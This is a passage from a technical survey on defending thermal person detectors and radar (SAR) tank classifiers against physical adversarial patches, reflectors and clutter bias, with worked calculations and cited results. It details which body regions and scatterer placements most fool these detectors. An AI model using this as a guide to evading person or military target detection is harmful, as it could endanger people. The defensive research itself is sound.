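A thermal image has one value per pixel, compared with three in a colour photograph. It also has much less texture, which *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) attributes to different materials looking similar in the infrared. A model therefore has to rely mostly on an object's outline and its brightness relative to its surroundings.

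An object's brightness in a thermal image varies with the weather and the time of day. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and cars on clear days, on overcast days and at dusk. The grey levels of both changed, but which of the two was brighter mostly stayed the same.

In tests on FLIR ADAS, blurring the images with a radius of 4 pixels lowered the YOLOv8 detector's mean average precision from 68.7% to 46.6%. Turning about 1% of the pixels white lowered it to 49.9%. Small losses of detail can therefore greatly reduce an ordinary detector's accuracy, even though thermal images look smooth.

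It also matters which part of the object is hidden. *Thermal Topology Collapse* maps the areas that most influence a YOLOv3 detector, and in unattacked images they lie mainly on the torso. A mask over the torso would remove much of what this detector uses.

A person's height in pixels depends on the camera and the distance. The camera used for FLIR ADAS has a 13 mm lens and pixels about 17 micrometres wide, so a person 1.7 metres tall spans 120 pixels at 11 metres and 48 pixels at 27 metres. If the 384-pixel-wide camera used in *Thermal Topology Collapse* had the same field of view as the FLIR ADAS camera, the person would be about 29 pixels tall at 27 metres. With a 160-pixel-wide camera and that field of view, they would be 12 pixels tall.

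Infrared attack and defense studies often leave out people who appear small in the image. *Thermal Topology Collapse* and Strack and colleagues both use only people taller than 120 pixels. *Thermal Topology Collapse* does so to avoid unstable training and evaluation on very small targets. Such a person is 11 metres away, a distance that a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers in 0.8 seconds.

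This filter left Strack and colleagues with 1,253 images from FLIR ADAS. Wei, Yu and Huang selected 9,900 images with pedestrians from the same collection. The comparison suggests that only about one pedestrian image in eight shows a person that tall, though the two groups may have used different versions of the collection.

### Masks on a small person

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a 512-by-512-pixel thermal image contains a person, and the person is 18 pixels wide and 48 pixels tall. The defender wants a certificate against an 8-by-8-pixel patch. These sizes are illustrative, and the results below are calculated from them, not measured.

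With PatchCleanser's standard six mask positions per axis, each mask is 92 pixels on a side. A single mask can hide the whole person in about 53% of the person's possible positions, and a pair of masks can do so in 96%. Certification then fails because the classifier would have to report a person in an image that no longer shows one.

Masks of 12 pixels would leave most of the person visible, but covering the image takes 101 positions per axis, or 10,201 masks. Certifying one thermal image would then require classifying about 52 million copies of it, each with one or two masks. At 17 milliseconds per copy, the time PatchCleanser's undefended classifier took per photograph, this would take about ten days. Even the first round of masking, which the defense runs on every image in use, would take almost three minutes.

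Cropping the image around the person makes the masks smaller without increasing their number. In a 64-by-64 crop, six mask positions per axis give masks 17 pixels wide, nearly as wide as the person.

| Image side | Side of permitted region | Mask side | Number of masks | Images to check | Most of the person that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 92 | 36 | 666 | 100% |
| 512 | 8 | 12 | 10,201 | 52,035,301 | 33% |
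| 64 | 8 | 17 | 36 | 666 | 67% |
| 64 | 8 | 12 | 144 | 10,440 | 33% |
| 64 | 12 | 20 | 36 | 666 | 83% |
| 64 | 14 | 22 | 36 | 666 | 92% |

The last column shows the worst case for alignment, with the person modelled as a solid rectangle. If the person is exactly in the centre of the crop, two 17-pixel masks can hide at most 55% of the rectangle. The row with 144 masks looks the most promising, because checking 10,440 small images takes only about three minutes at the same speed.

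The last two rows use larger permitted regions. The universal cold patch in *Thermal Topology Collapse* is a quarter as wide as the person is tall, or 12 pixels here. A 14-pixel region would hold an 8-pixel patch with 3 pixels on each side for blur. That margin hides little of a large object, but here it makes two masks large enough to hide almost the whole person.

Enlarging the crop doesn't help, because the patch and the masks grow with it. A sharper camera would help by capturing more detail in the visible part of the person. But a patch on clothing covers the same share of the person at any resolution, so the masks would still hide about as much of the person.

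Column voting is even less suitable for an upright person. With columns 6 pixels wide, at most 23 of the 64 columns in the crop show any part of the person, and the vote bound requires a lead of more than 26. With horizontal bands 6 pixels high, up to 53 of the 64 bands show part of the person, so the required lead is possible in principle, but each band shows only a short slice of a warm shape, which a classifier could easily confuse with an engine or a chimney.

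### Finding the person before cropping

An attacker can target the step that chooses the crop. Most infrared patches are designed to hide a person from a detector. If an ordinary detector proposes the crop's location, such a patch also prevents the crop, and the certified classifier never runs.

The attacker may also succeed without hiding the person. If a patch shifts the detector's box by a few pixels, the crop starts in a different place, and every pixel in it may have a new value. If the system then enlarges the crop to a standard size, a change in the box's size also changes the scale. Either change breaks the locality premise, which is that a small patch alters only a small part of the classifier's input.

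ObjectSeeker's half-images could protect the proposal step, but that method works least well against patterns on the object. A simpler solution is to classify every crop on a fixed grid, so that the image's contents can't affect where the crops lie. With 64-pixel windows starting every 16 pixels, a 512-by-512 image has 29 × 29 = 841 windows, and at least one contains the whole 48-pixel person. If the clean version of that window passes the two-mask check, the defense will report the person despite any permitted patch.

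One round of 36 masks for each window means 30,276 predictions, which take nearly nine minutes at 17 milliseconds each. People at other distances require windows of other sizes, which add more predictions. Each extra window is also another chance for a false alarm, so the classifier must be very accurate on empty background. For a fixed camera pointed at a doorway, a few windows might be enough.

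### What to write into the masked pixels

PatchCleanser fills its masks with zeros. In the thermal images used for these attacks, zero appears black and means cold, so a zero-filled mask on a warm person resembles an insulating or cooling patch. To recover the right label, the defense needs a classifier that classifies the image correctly despite the kind of dark area that attackers use.

The pattern in *Thermal Topology Collapse* hid the most pedestrians when it was black (62%), but it still hid 54% at a grey level of 102 and 52% when white. Changing the fill may therefore help, but covering part of the body can hide the person whatever the shade.

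In the earlier gain-control example, the person had a grey level of 213 and the background 85. If two masks cover 67% of the person and fill that area with zeros, the average grey level over the person falls to about 70, which is darker than the background. If the masks use the background's grey level instead, the average is about 127, and the person still appears warmer than the background.

The defender can fill the masked area with any values without weakening the proof, provided that the hidden pixels don't influence them. A constant grey taken from the training images and the average of the visible pixels around the mask both work. An average over the whole image does not, because a hot or cold patch would change it even when the mask covers the patch.

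Another option is to mark the hidden pixels in the classifier's input. Strack and colleagues expanded the single infrared channel to three to start from a network trained on colour photographs. A defender could use one of those channels as the marker, much like Levine and Feizi's encoding. The classifier could then distinguish masked pixels from cold material, although its earlier training on colour photographs might transfer less well.

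Vision transformers can drop hidden tokens, but tokens rarely line up with the masks. If the 64-pixel crop is enlarged to 224 pixels, a mask is 60 pixels wide and can touch five 16-pixel tokens in each direction. Dropping every touched token removes an area 80 pixels wide, and two such areas can cover 95% of the person. If the model drops only the completely hidden tokens, more of the person remains, but tokens along the mask's edge still contain fill. Dropping tokens had little effect on accuracy in Salman and colleagues' tests on photographs, so it may improve speed more than certified accuracy.

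### Restoring what a patch or mask hides

An image generator can also fill the gap with plausible content. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* presents DIFFender, a defense that tries to find the patch and then redraws that area. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise.

DIFFender finds the patch by adding noise to the image and removing the noise twice, once with a text prompt and once with an empty prompt. The two results tend to differ most inside an adversarial patch. The defense averages three such comparisons, marks the areas with large differences, and enlarges them slightly before redrawing them.

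DIFFender had to be adapted for infrared because its diffusion model was trained mostly on visible-light images. The adaptation used 10 infrared images to learn a prompt for the infrared style and 8 attacked images to tune the defense. It also added training objectives that favour even temperatures and correct edges. On unattacked images processed by DIFFender, the detector missed 42.2% of pedestrians without these changes and 7.0% with them.

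The defense was tested on 128 images from LLVIP, a collection of night scenes, cropped around pedestrians. All showed pedestrians that the undefended detector found with high confidence. The patch covered 150 pixels, or about 15% of the target. If both figures refer to area, the target covered about 1,000 pixels, roughly the size of a person 20 pixels wide and 50 tall.

| Attack and detector | Success without defense | Success with DIFFender |
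|---|---|---|
| Insulating patch, YOLOv3 | 84.4% | 14.8% |
| Insulating patch, Faster R-CNN | 86.7% | 17.2% |
| Visible-and-infrared patch, YOLOv3 | 89.1% | 10.2% |
| Visible-and-infrared patch, Faster R-CNN | 78.1% | 19.5% |

In a physical test, DIFFender reduced the success rate of the visible-and-infrared patch from 76.6% to 19.5% when viewed from the front, but only from 53.9% to 28.9% at 30 degrees.

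These results are encouraging, because the detectors could usually still find a person after DIFFender had replaced part of the body. They don't show how well a detector would work if the masked area were left empty. On photographs, the DIFFender experiments compared restoring the masked area with filling it with zeros. With zeros, the Inception-v3 classifier was 86.3% accurate on clean images and 84.0% accurate under an attack adapted to the defense. With restoration, it was 91.4% and 88.3% accurate. The difference could be larger on thermal images, where zeros look like cold material.

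DIFFender gives no guarantee, because an attacker might design a patch that it fails to find. The paper reports tests on photographs against attacks that account for the defense, but no such tests on infrared images.

A certified defense could still use the restoration step. If the generator received only the visible pixels and used fixed random numbers, it would generate the same content for x ⊙ m\* and x′ ⊙ m\*, so PatchCleanser's proof would hold. The generator would have to run separately for every masked image, and it might add a person where there was none.

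### Training on partly hidden people

Strack and colleagues trained a detector on images of people with randomly covered body parts, a method they call patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD). POD adds a random number of square patches of varying size, rotation and position to each training image. Each patch is black, contains random noise, or shows an inverted copy of the area it covers. The detector learns to find both people and patches, but the classification part of training gives people nine times as much weight as patches.

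Strack and colleagues used YOLOv5 and simulated attacks to compare POD with a slower version that also generates adversarial patches during training. The table gives average precision over five runs.

| Training | No attack | Random noise patch | Patch made for visible light | Warming and cooling pastes | Insulating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 64.4% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 50.1% |
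| POD | 93.6% | 80.8% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 91.3% |
| POD without learning to find patches | 91.9% | 84.1% | 50.9% | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| POD with adversarial patches | 94.0% | 81.6% | 76.4% | 74.3% | 90.9% |

The first four columns come from 84 FLIR ADAS images showing 154 people. The last comes from 97 images in the CVC-14 collection, where standard training and POD both scored about 98% without an attack. Each CVC-14 image had its own patch with an optimised shape and location, although POD had trained only on squares. The patch made for visible light has a fine texture that materials cannot reproduce in infrared, so it can only be tested digitally.

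A patch of random noise lowered the standard detector's precision by 28 points. The patch wasn't optimised to fool the detector, so this drop is close to a direct measurement of visibility. With POD, the drop was 13 points. POD's precision was only about four points lower against the pastes than against random noise, and Strack and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors come from simply covering the body. Hidden body parts therefore still cause errors after suitable training, even on people more than 120 pixels tall.

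Training on black patches alone was less effective against textured attacks than training on inverted patches alone. Precision was 41.1% compared with 78.0% against the visible-light patch, and 69.2% compared with 78.6% against the pastes. A certified masking defense doesn't need varied training patches, because its classifier only has to recognise clean images covered by the defender's own masks, and the defender can train on masks with the same sizes and fill.

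Strack and colleagues argue that infrared patches are less effective than researchers had believed. They show that training that takes little compute can stop many existing patterns from working, but they don't state whether the attacker optimised the patterns again after each detector was trained. They also assume that physical attacks can be at most as effective as simulated ones, but several physical infrared attacks did better than their simulations under the conditions tested.

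### Training against other changes

Wei, Yu and Huang tested three general defenses against their insulating patch. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on the undefended detector, 85.6% after smoothing the image, 78.8% after adding random noise, and 64.6% after adversarial training (training on attacked images). Smoothing did little because the patch has almost the same grey level everywhere. The test included only images in which the detector had originally found the pedestrian with high confidence.

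KGAT, by Zhao and colleagues, also uses adversarial training but accounts for the order of grey levels in a thermal image. It compares the order inside the detector's predicted boxes with the order inside the correct boxes, and gives more weight to training images where the two differ. It also gives more weight to images with a stable order, such as one in which people are usually brighter than a certain kind of object.

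KGAT worked well against attacks that change every pixel slightly. On FLIR ADAS, it raised YOLOv8's score under one such attack from 7.9% to 52.9%, although the score on clean images fell from 68.7% to 63.6%. It was much less effective against the insulating patch, which still succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% under the training method that KGAT extends.

Both methods train on small changes spread over the image, which don't prepare a detector for a missing torso. POD trains on images with covered areas, and so does the retraining in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, which sharply reduced the success of that paper's attack. These two defenses appear to work better against patches, but the comparison is rough because the detectors, images and attack procedures differ.

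### From surviving known patches to a certificate

None of these infrared defenses is certified, so their results hold only for the attacks tested, and attackers keep finding new patterns. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports patches with learned outlines that hide people better than earlier infrared attacks. It also criticises earlier work's inconsistent test procedures, which make it hard to tell how much protection a defense adds.

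High average accuracy on covered images would not be enough for certification. With 36 masks, the classifier must correctly label all 666 versions of an image that have one or two masks applied. If it were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, only about 0.1% of images would pass. Real errors cluster on difficult images, so the true share should be much higher, but it cannot be calculated from average precision under an attack.

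To test visibility directly, a researcher could train a classifier on masked thermal crops, run the two-mask check on clean crops, and report certified accuracy separately for people 30, 50 and 120 pixels tall. The researcher could also use the raw FLIR ADAS images to compare fill values under a fixed mapping. POD gives some reason to expect useful results for nearby people and small patches. The standard masks would probably hide too much of a person 48 pixels tall if the patch were a quarter of that height.

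## Where the signature of a radar target lies in the image

In a photograph of a tank, a sticker on the turret changes only the pixels it covers. A radar computes its image from distances and phases, so one part of a tank can affect pixels in several places. Most of the evidence for the tank's type is in a few bright points, which change with the viewing angle.

The running example is the T-72, a Soviet tank and one of the ten vehicles in MSTAR. Most radar recognition studies rely on this image collection, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defense research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. Each image shows one vehicle, seen from an aircraft. The images cover all sides of the vehicles at several depression angles, which measure how steeply the radar points down.

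### How echoes become pixels

The radar combines in phase the echoes it receives along its flight path, as Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAIPAS*, a paper on simulated attacks. The two axes of the image come from different measurements.

Range, the distance from the radar, comes from the delay of the echo. If one point lies d metres behind another, its echo arrives 2d/c seconds later, where c is the speed of light. A signal of bandwidth B can separate two echoes whose delays differ by about 1/B, so the range resolution is

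c / (2B).

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists MSTAR's bandwidth as 0.59 gigahertz, which gives a range resolution of 0.25 metres.

Cross-range, the position along the flight direction, comes from changes in phase. MSTAR's radar worked at 9.6 gigahertz, where the wavelength λ is 3.1 centimetres. An echo's phase goes through a full cycle whenever the distance to the reflecting point changes by half a wavelength. As the aircraft flies past, its distance to the front of the tank changes at a different rate from its distance to the rear, and the radar can use this difference to separate them. If the radar observes the tank over a total angle φₘ, in radians, the cross-range resolution is about

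λ / (2φₘ).

Peng and colleagues use an angle of 0.051 radians, or 2.9 degrees, which gives a resolution of 0.31 metres. An aircraft 5 kilometres away must fly about 255 metres to cover that angle.

The image is formed from a grid of samples at 85 frequencies and 85 viewing angles, which is resampled onto a rectangular grid. The samples are multiplied by a window that gives less weight to those near the edges, and zeros are added to enlarge the grid to 128 by 128. A Fourier transform then produces the image. Most recognition models use only the magnitude of each pixel and discard its phase.

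The Fourier transform calculates each pixel from all the samples, and each sample contains echoes from every illuminated part of the scene. In the sum for a given pixel, the echoes from other places largely cancel, but not completely. Masking the raw readings before processing them, which worked for thermal gain control, does not work for radar because no block of raw samples contains only one reflector's echo.

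MSTAR's pixels are roughly 0.2 metres wide. A T-72's hull, about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide, therefore covers about 35 by 18 pixels, or 4% of a 128-by-128 image.

### The attributed scattering center model

A scatterer is a part of an object that returns a strong echo. At high frequencies, a few isolated scatterers such as corners and flat plates dominate the echo of a man-made target, according to Potter and Moses (1997), in *Attributed scattering centers for SAR ATR*. Gerry, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *A parametric model for synthetic aperture radar measurements*, describe the echo of each scatterer as a function of frequency and viewing angle. In the version that Peng and colleagues use, a scatterer contributes

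E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)] · exp(−2πfγ sin φ).

Here f is the frequency, f₀ the centre frequency, φ the viewing angle measured from the middle of the observation, and j the square root of −1. The function sinc(u) is sin(u)/u. Seven parameters describe the scatterer:

- A is its strength.
- x and y are its positions in range and cross-range. They determine the delay and the change of phase.
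- α describes how its strength varies with frequency, which depends on its shape.
- L is its length, and φ̄ is the viewing angle at which its long side faces the radar.
- γ describes how the strength of a very short scatterer varies with viewing angle.

The tank's total echo is the sum of these contributions.

| Structure | Type | α |
|---|---|---|
| Trihedral (three plates meeting in a corner) | Localized | 1 |
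| Top hat (a cylinder standing on a plate) | Localized | 0.5 |
| Sphere | Localized | 0 |
| Diffraction at a corner | Localized | −1 |
| Dihedral (two plates meeting along a fold) | Distributed | 1 |
| Cylinder | Distributed | 0.5 |
| Edge seen from the side | Distributed | 0 |
| Diffraction along an edge | Distributed | −0.5 |

In the model, localized scatterers have zero length and produce a single bright spot, while distributed scatterers have a positive length and produce a response that spans several pixels. A fold 1 metre long would cover about five pixels in cross-range.

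For the MSTAR radar, length distinguishes these structures better than α does. The radar's frequencies lie within about 3% of the centre frequency, so a trihedral and a sphere that are equally strong at that frequency differ by only about 3% at the edges of the band.

The echo from a long structure also depends strongly on direction. The sinc factor first reaches zero when sin(φ − φ̄) = λ/(2L). This happens 0.9 degrees from the facing direction for a length of 1 metre and 0.3 degrees for 3 metres. A straight edge on the hull can therefore appear as a bright line in one image and almost vanish after the tank turns by a few degrees.

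### How one part of a tank affects distant pixels

Image formation theory generally assumes stationary, isolated point scatterers on a flat plane. Zurk, Matzner and colleagues point out in *Electromagnetic Modeling for Interpretation of Airborne SAR Imagery* that most natural scenes don't satisfy this assumption. Sidelobes, which are weaker copies of a bright point, appear even in scenes that do satisfy it. The examples below are calculations rather than measurements, and apply textbook geometry to a T-72 about 2.2 metres high, seen at MSTAR's depression angle of 15 degrees.

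Without a window, the strongest sidelobes have about 22% of the peak's amplitude. A window lowers them but widens the peak, which may be why Peng and colleagues give MSTAR's resolution as 1 foot (0.30 metres) even though the bandwidth allows 0.25 metres. Sidelobes suppressed to −30 decibels have 10^(−30/20), or about 3%, of the peak's amplitude, which is a grey level of about 8 if the peak is at 255. MSTAR's window has a nominal level of −35 decibels, which leaves 1.8%, or a grey level of 4 or 5. The sidelobes lie mainly along two lines through the bright point, one in range and one in cross-range.

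Whether such a sidelobe matters depends on the clutter, the echo from the ground and vegetation around the target. If a bright point has 10 times the clutter's amplitude, a sidelobe at 1.8% of the point's amplitude has 18% of the clutter's. If the point has 100 times the clutter's amplitude, the sidelobe has 1.8 times the clutter's and would be plainly visible.

Logarithmic scaling makes weak sidelobes more prominent. On a scale that covers 60 decibels below the peak, a sidelobe at −35 decibels lies 42% of the way from black to white. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained classifiers on the logarithm of MSTAR's pixel strengths. The change outside a bright spot is small on a linear scale but never exactly zero, and masking certificates require it to be zero.

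Layover arises because the radar measures distance. The roof of the turret is closer to the radar than the ground directly below it, so it appears shifted toward the radar in the image. For a point at height h and a depression angle δ, the shift is h × tan δ. At 15 degrees, the turret roof shifts by 0.6 metres, or about three pixels. The top of a 20-metre tree shifts by 5.4 metres, so a tree standing behind the tank could appear on top of it.

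The tank's shadow falls on the side away from the radar and has a length of h / tan δ. At δ = 15 degrees, it is 8.2 metres long, longer than the hull. If someone puts a box 1 metre high on the turret roof, its top appears 0.9 metres closer to the radar than it really is, and the tip of its shadow falls 11.9 metres away on the far side. These two changes are more than 60 pixels apart, about half the width of the image. In a photograph, the box would cover one small area, although sunlight could also cast a shadow.

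Echoes that bounce more than once can appear away from the surfaces that reflected them. A wave that bounces off both plates of a dihedral travels the same distance as one that goes straight to the fold and back. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) therefore places a dihedral scatterer at the middle of its fold and a trihedral one at the point where its three planes meet.

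The side of a tank forms a dihedral with the flat ground beside it, and the dihedral's echo appears along the base of the hull. If the side is 1 metre high, waves can reach it after bouncing off ground up to 3.7 metres in front of the tank. A change to that ground can therefore alter the bright line at the base of the hull. Echoes that take more complicated paths travel farther, so they appear farther from the radar. An echo that travels 4 metres more than the direct one appears 2 metres behind its source, possibly in the tank's shadow.

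Moving objects appear in the wrong place because the radar treats every phase change as a result of its own flight. If a radar at distance R flies at speed V, an object approaching it at speed v shifts in cross-range by about Rv/V. For a radar 5 kilometres away flying at 100 metres per second, a tank approaching at 1 metre per second appears 50 metres from its true position. If the tank is parked but the tip of its turning gun approaches the radar at 0.1 metres per second, the tip appears 5 metres from its true position. Movement can also blur a target, an effect that Zhou and colleagues list in their radar survey.

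Brightness scaling can then spread a change to every pixel, as it does in thermal images. Peng and colleagues scale each image to a range from 0 to 1 and note that an echo stronger than any from the target can dim the whole target if that echo's peak sets the scale. Shaya instead uses the 1st and 99th percentiles. When part of the image is masked, he calculates these percentiles from the visible pixels only, so the hidden part doesn't affect the scaling of the rest.

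### Bright points that change with the viewing angle

Moving the sensor 2 degrees around a T-72 tank changes a photograph little but can make a bright point disappear from a radar image. Suppose two equally strong scatterers share a pixel, lie 0.2 metres apart in cross-range and return echoes that arrive in step. Turning the tank by 2.2 degrees changes the difference between their round-trip distances by half a wavelength, so the echoes cancel.

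Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, followed the 40 strongest bright points of an MSTAR T-72 as the viewing direction changed. They corrected for the rotation and counted how many points stayed in place. Very few persisted continuously over even 5 degrees. The count was higher when it included points that disappeared and came back, and it then fell slowly with angle. They therefore stored a separate model of each vehicle for every degree. The parts of a vehicle that can produce strong echoes stay the same, but according to *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation*, which of them do so depends partly on how the radar observes the target.

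Kim (2001) reports in *Exploring Scatterer Anisotropy in Synthetic Aperture Radar via Sub-aperture Analysis* that standard imaging methods don't always model this dependence on viewing direction well. The dependence can help a recognition system that has several images. Bhanu and Jones (2002) report in *Exploiting azimuthal variance of scatterers for multiple-look SAR recognition* that recognition results from different directions are independent, even when the directions are close together. A system that combines several views therefore has a chance to correct an error made in one of them.

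Jones and Bhanu also compared real images of a T-72 with its turret pointing forward to images with the turret turned by 45 degrees. On average, only 17% of the 40 strongest points stayed on the same pixel, and 58% stayed within one pixel. Turning the turret probably caused only part of this change, because in simulated images of a T-72, 48% of the strongest points stayed on the same pixel even after a 90-degree turn. The real images may also have differed slightly in viewing direction and alignment.

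These results make it hard to predict which pixels a classifier needs. A mask that hides two unimportant points at one angle may hide the two most informative ones when the angle changes by a few degrees. A certificate for one image of the T-72 therefore doesn't apply to the next image of the same tank.

The shadow is a second source of evidence because it shows the tank's outline from the radar's direction. Shaya cites an MSTAR study by Heiligers and Huizing in which a network reached 77.0% accuracy from the shadow alone and 97.2% from the target alone. But the shadow changes with the depression angle. In MSTAR's standard test, researchers train a classifier at 17 degrees and test it at 15, where the T-72's shadow is about 14% longer.

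Larger differences in depression angle reduce accuracy much more. Shaya tested their effect on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, and kept the amount of training data fixed. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles didn't help.

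Gaps in the training data can also cause systematic misidentifications. In another test, Shaya removed the training images at the test angle for 10 of the 40 types and kept them for the other 30. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the 10 types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of the 10 types to the other 30 types. A patch certificate does not protect against these errors, because they are not caused by a patch.

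### How much classifiers rely on MSTAR's background

Clutter should not contain information about the type of vehicle, but in MSTAR it does, probably because conditions differed from vehicle to vehicle and were similar in the training and test images. Researchers have known about this problem since 2004, and Shaya recently measured it with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network.

He trained and tested the network on whole images, images with only a central square visible, and images with a central square set to zero. For MSTAR, the visible square was 64 pixels wide and the zeroed square was 96. For ATRNet-STAR, both squares were 80 pixels wide and centred on the vehicle.

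| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With the central square hidden, the MSTAR network had only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, yet it still identified almost three quarters of the vehicles. The T-72's shadow is unlikely to explain this, because it should lie within the hidden square. By the calculation above, the shadow of the turret roof ends about 41 pixels from the tank's centre, and the square extends to 48.

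The "vehicle only" result of 98.5% doesn't show that the network can work without the background. A T-72's hull fills only about 15% of the visible square, and the rest contains shadow and clutter.

On new scenes, the ATRNet-STAR network did better without the background, so the background was misleading it. Training on more radar data didn't solve the problem. When Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, the model identified 79.2% of the MSTAR vehicles from the background alone, about six percentage points more than ConvNeXt.

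In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated how much networks trained on whole MSTAR images rely on each region. They divided every image into target, shadow and clutter, replaced different combinations of these regions with noise, and calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the average amount it added to the score for the correct vehicle.

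Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total across eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most accurate network on the test set, also relied most on clutter, with shares of 50% clutter, 27% target and 23% shadow. A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, had shares of 36% clutter, 45% target and 20% shadow. Its score for four of the ten vehicles was higher, on average, when noise replaced the target.

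Part of the explanation is the ratio of each target's brightness to that of its surroundings. This ratio differed between vehicle types but was similar in the training and test images, so it helped to identify the type. All the scenes were flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of vegetation affect its radar echo. When they varied the clutter's brightness to remove the differences between types, the networks relied less on the clutter. Large networks still used it, apparently by recognising its texture.

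*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that two standard networks became less accurate within MSTAR as the images included more background. This is compatible with the other results if background gives a network both useful clues and irrelevant variation, and the balance depends on the network and its training.

Clutter bias makes the visibility premise especially hard to test on MSTAR. A classifier that recognises the grass around the T-72 could pass PatchCleanser's two-mask check even when the masks hide the whole tank. The certificate would be valid for that image, but certified accuracy would poorly predict performance on a T-72 parked elsewhere.

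An ordinary classifier may not have learned to do this. Shaya cites a study by Belloni and colleagues in which masking the target reduced a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 27%, while removing the clutter reduced it to 33%. But masking defenses usually train their classifier on partly hidden images, which could teach it to rely on the clutter when the target is hidden. A researcher could check for this by testing the classifier with the entire vehicle hidden. If accuracy stays well above 10%, some of the certificates probably depend on the background.

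## What reflectors, absorbers and jamming change in a radar image

An attacker can change a radar image by adding reflectors to the scene, by weakening the target's own echoes, or by transmitting signals to the radar. Researchers have simulated attacks of each kind against neural networks, and several succeed most of the time. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack against a real radar in flight.

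A patch certificate depends only on which pixels an attack can change, not on how often the attack succeeds. A single reflector mostly changes one small spot, while a noise transmitter can cover a strip or the whole image. If the system scales brightness to the brightest pixel, a single reflector can change all the other pixels too.

### Adding scatterers

Peng and colleagues add artificial scatterers to MSTAR images. They choose a type of structure, such as a trihedral or an edge, and use the attributed scattering center model to calculate how it would appear. They then adjust its strength, position, length and orientation until the classifier misclassifies the image. The model restricts the attack to patterns that a scatterer could produce, whereas a patch certificate covers any pixel values inside the patch.

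The attack was tested on eight networks with 1,000 images that all eight had classified correctly. The fooling rate is the share of these images that a network misclassified after the attack.

| Scatterers | Average fooling rate | Range across networks | Pixels with 99% of the added energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 39.5–67.3% | 50 |
| 2 | 77.1% | 62.8–87.4% | 79 |
| 3 | 87.2% | 74.8–93.0% | 96 |

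The pixel counts are averages for images of 88 by 88 pixels. Three scatterers therefore put almost all their energy into about 1.2% of the image, less than the 2% that a typical patch covers. LAVAN, a patch attack made for photographs, fooled the same networks 38.9% of the time, ranging from 2.7% to 93.8% depending on the network.

The remaining 1% of the energy falls outside the counted pixels. If it were spread evenly, the average change that Peng and colleagues report implies that a single scatterer would change each of those outside pixels by less than one grey level out of 255. In practice, sidelobes concentrate the energy along two lines, where the change can be several levels.

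These fooling rates are probably higher than a real attack would achieve, partly because many of the scatterers are in the vehicle's shadow. The radar's signal doesn't reach the ground there, so a real reflector would return almost no echo. Peng and colleagues found that starting the search on the vehicle or its shadow worked much better than starting it in the background, with fooling rates of 45.6% and 20.9% in a shorter test with one scatterer. The most vulnerable areas were mainly shadows and the sides of the vehicle.

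*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the scatterers on the vehicle. Its optimisation rewards positions on the vehicle and moves scatterers back if they drift off it. Scatterers placed this way could also travel with a moving vehicle, although the attack covers only stationary vehicles seen from a known direction.

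Ye and colleagues attacked nine classifiers using 100 MSTAR images and one to three scatterers. Their method succeeded significantly more often than Peng and colleagues' method when both were restricted to scatterers on the vehicle. However, they restricted the older method by deleting any scatterers it had placed off the vehicle. This shows that the older attack relied on those positions, but not how well it would have worked if it had searched only on the vehicle.

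The simulated attack also has the advantage of being able to use long structures. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, distributed scatterers, such as folds and edges, fooled the networks 57.5% of the time, about 35 percentage points more often than localized ones. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to distributed scatterers changing more pixels. The longest span five pixels, or about a metre. As calculated earlier, the echo of a structure this long can vanish if the viewing direction changes by 0.9 degrees, so the attacker would need to know the radar's direction very precisely.

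The simulation also adds the scatterer's brightness to the vehicle's brightness in each pixel. Peng and colleagues justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but that linearity applies to images that still contain phase. Real echoes add as waves, so a reflector on a bright part of the hull could darken a pixel. This simplification affects the predicted fooling rate but not a patch certificate.

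### Reflectors for an unknown viewing direction

SAIPAS, an attack by Lemeire and colleagues, doesn't require the attacker to know where the radar will be. It uses trihedral corner reflectors, each of which returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees of viewing direction. With four reflectors facing different ways, one is visible from any side.

SAIPAS optimises a single arrangement of reflectors for each vehicle type to work from all directions. It calculates each reflector's echo, including waves that bounce off two or three of its plates, and processes the signal into an image. The optimisation uses images about 10 degrees apart, and the test uses the others. The results below are for A-ConvNet, which was 99.6% accurate without an attack.

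| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the direction | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4, arranged at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
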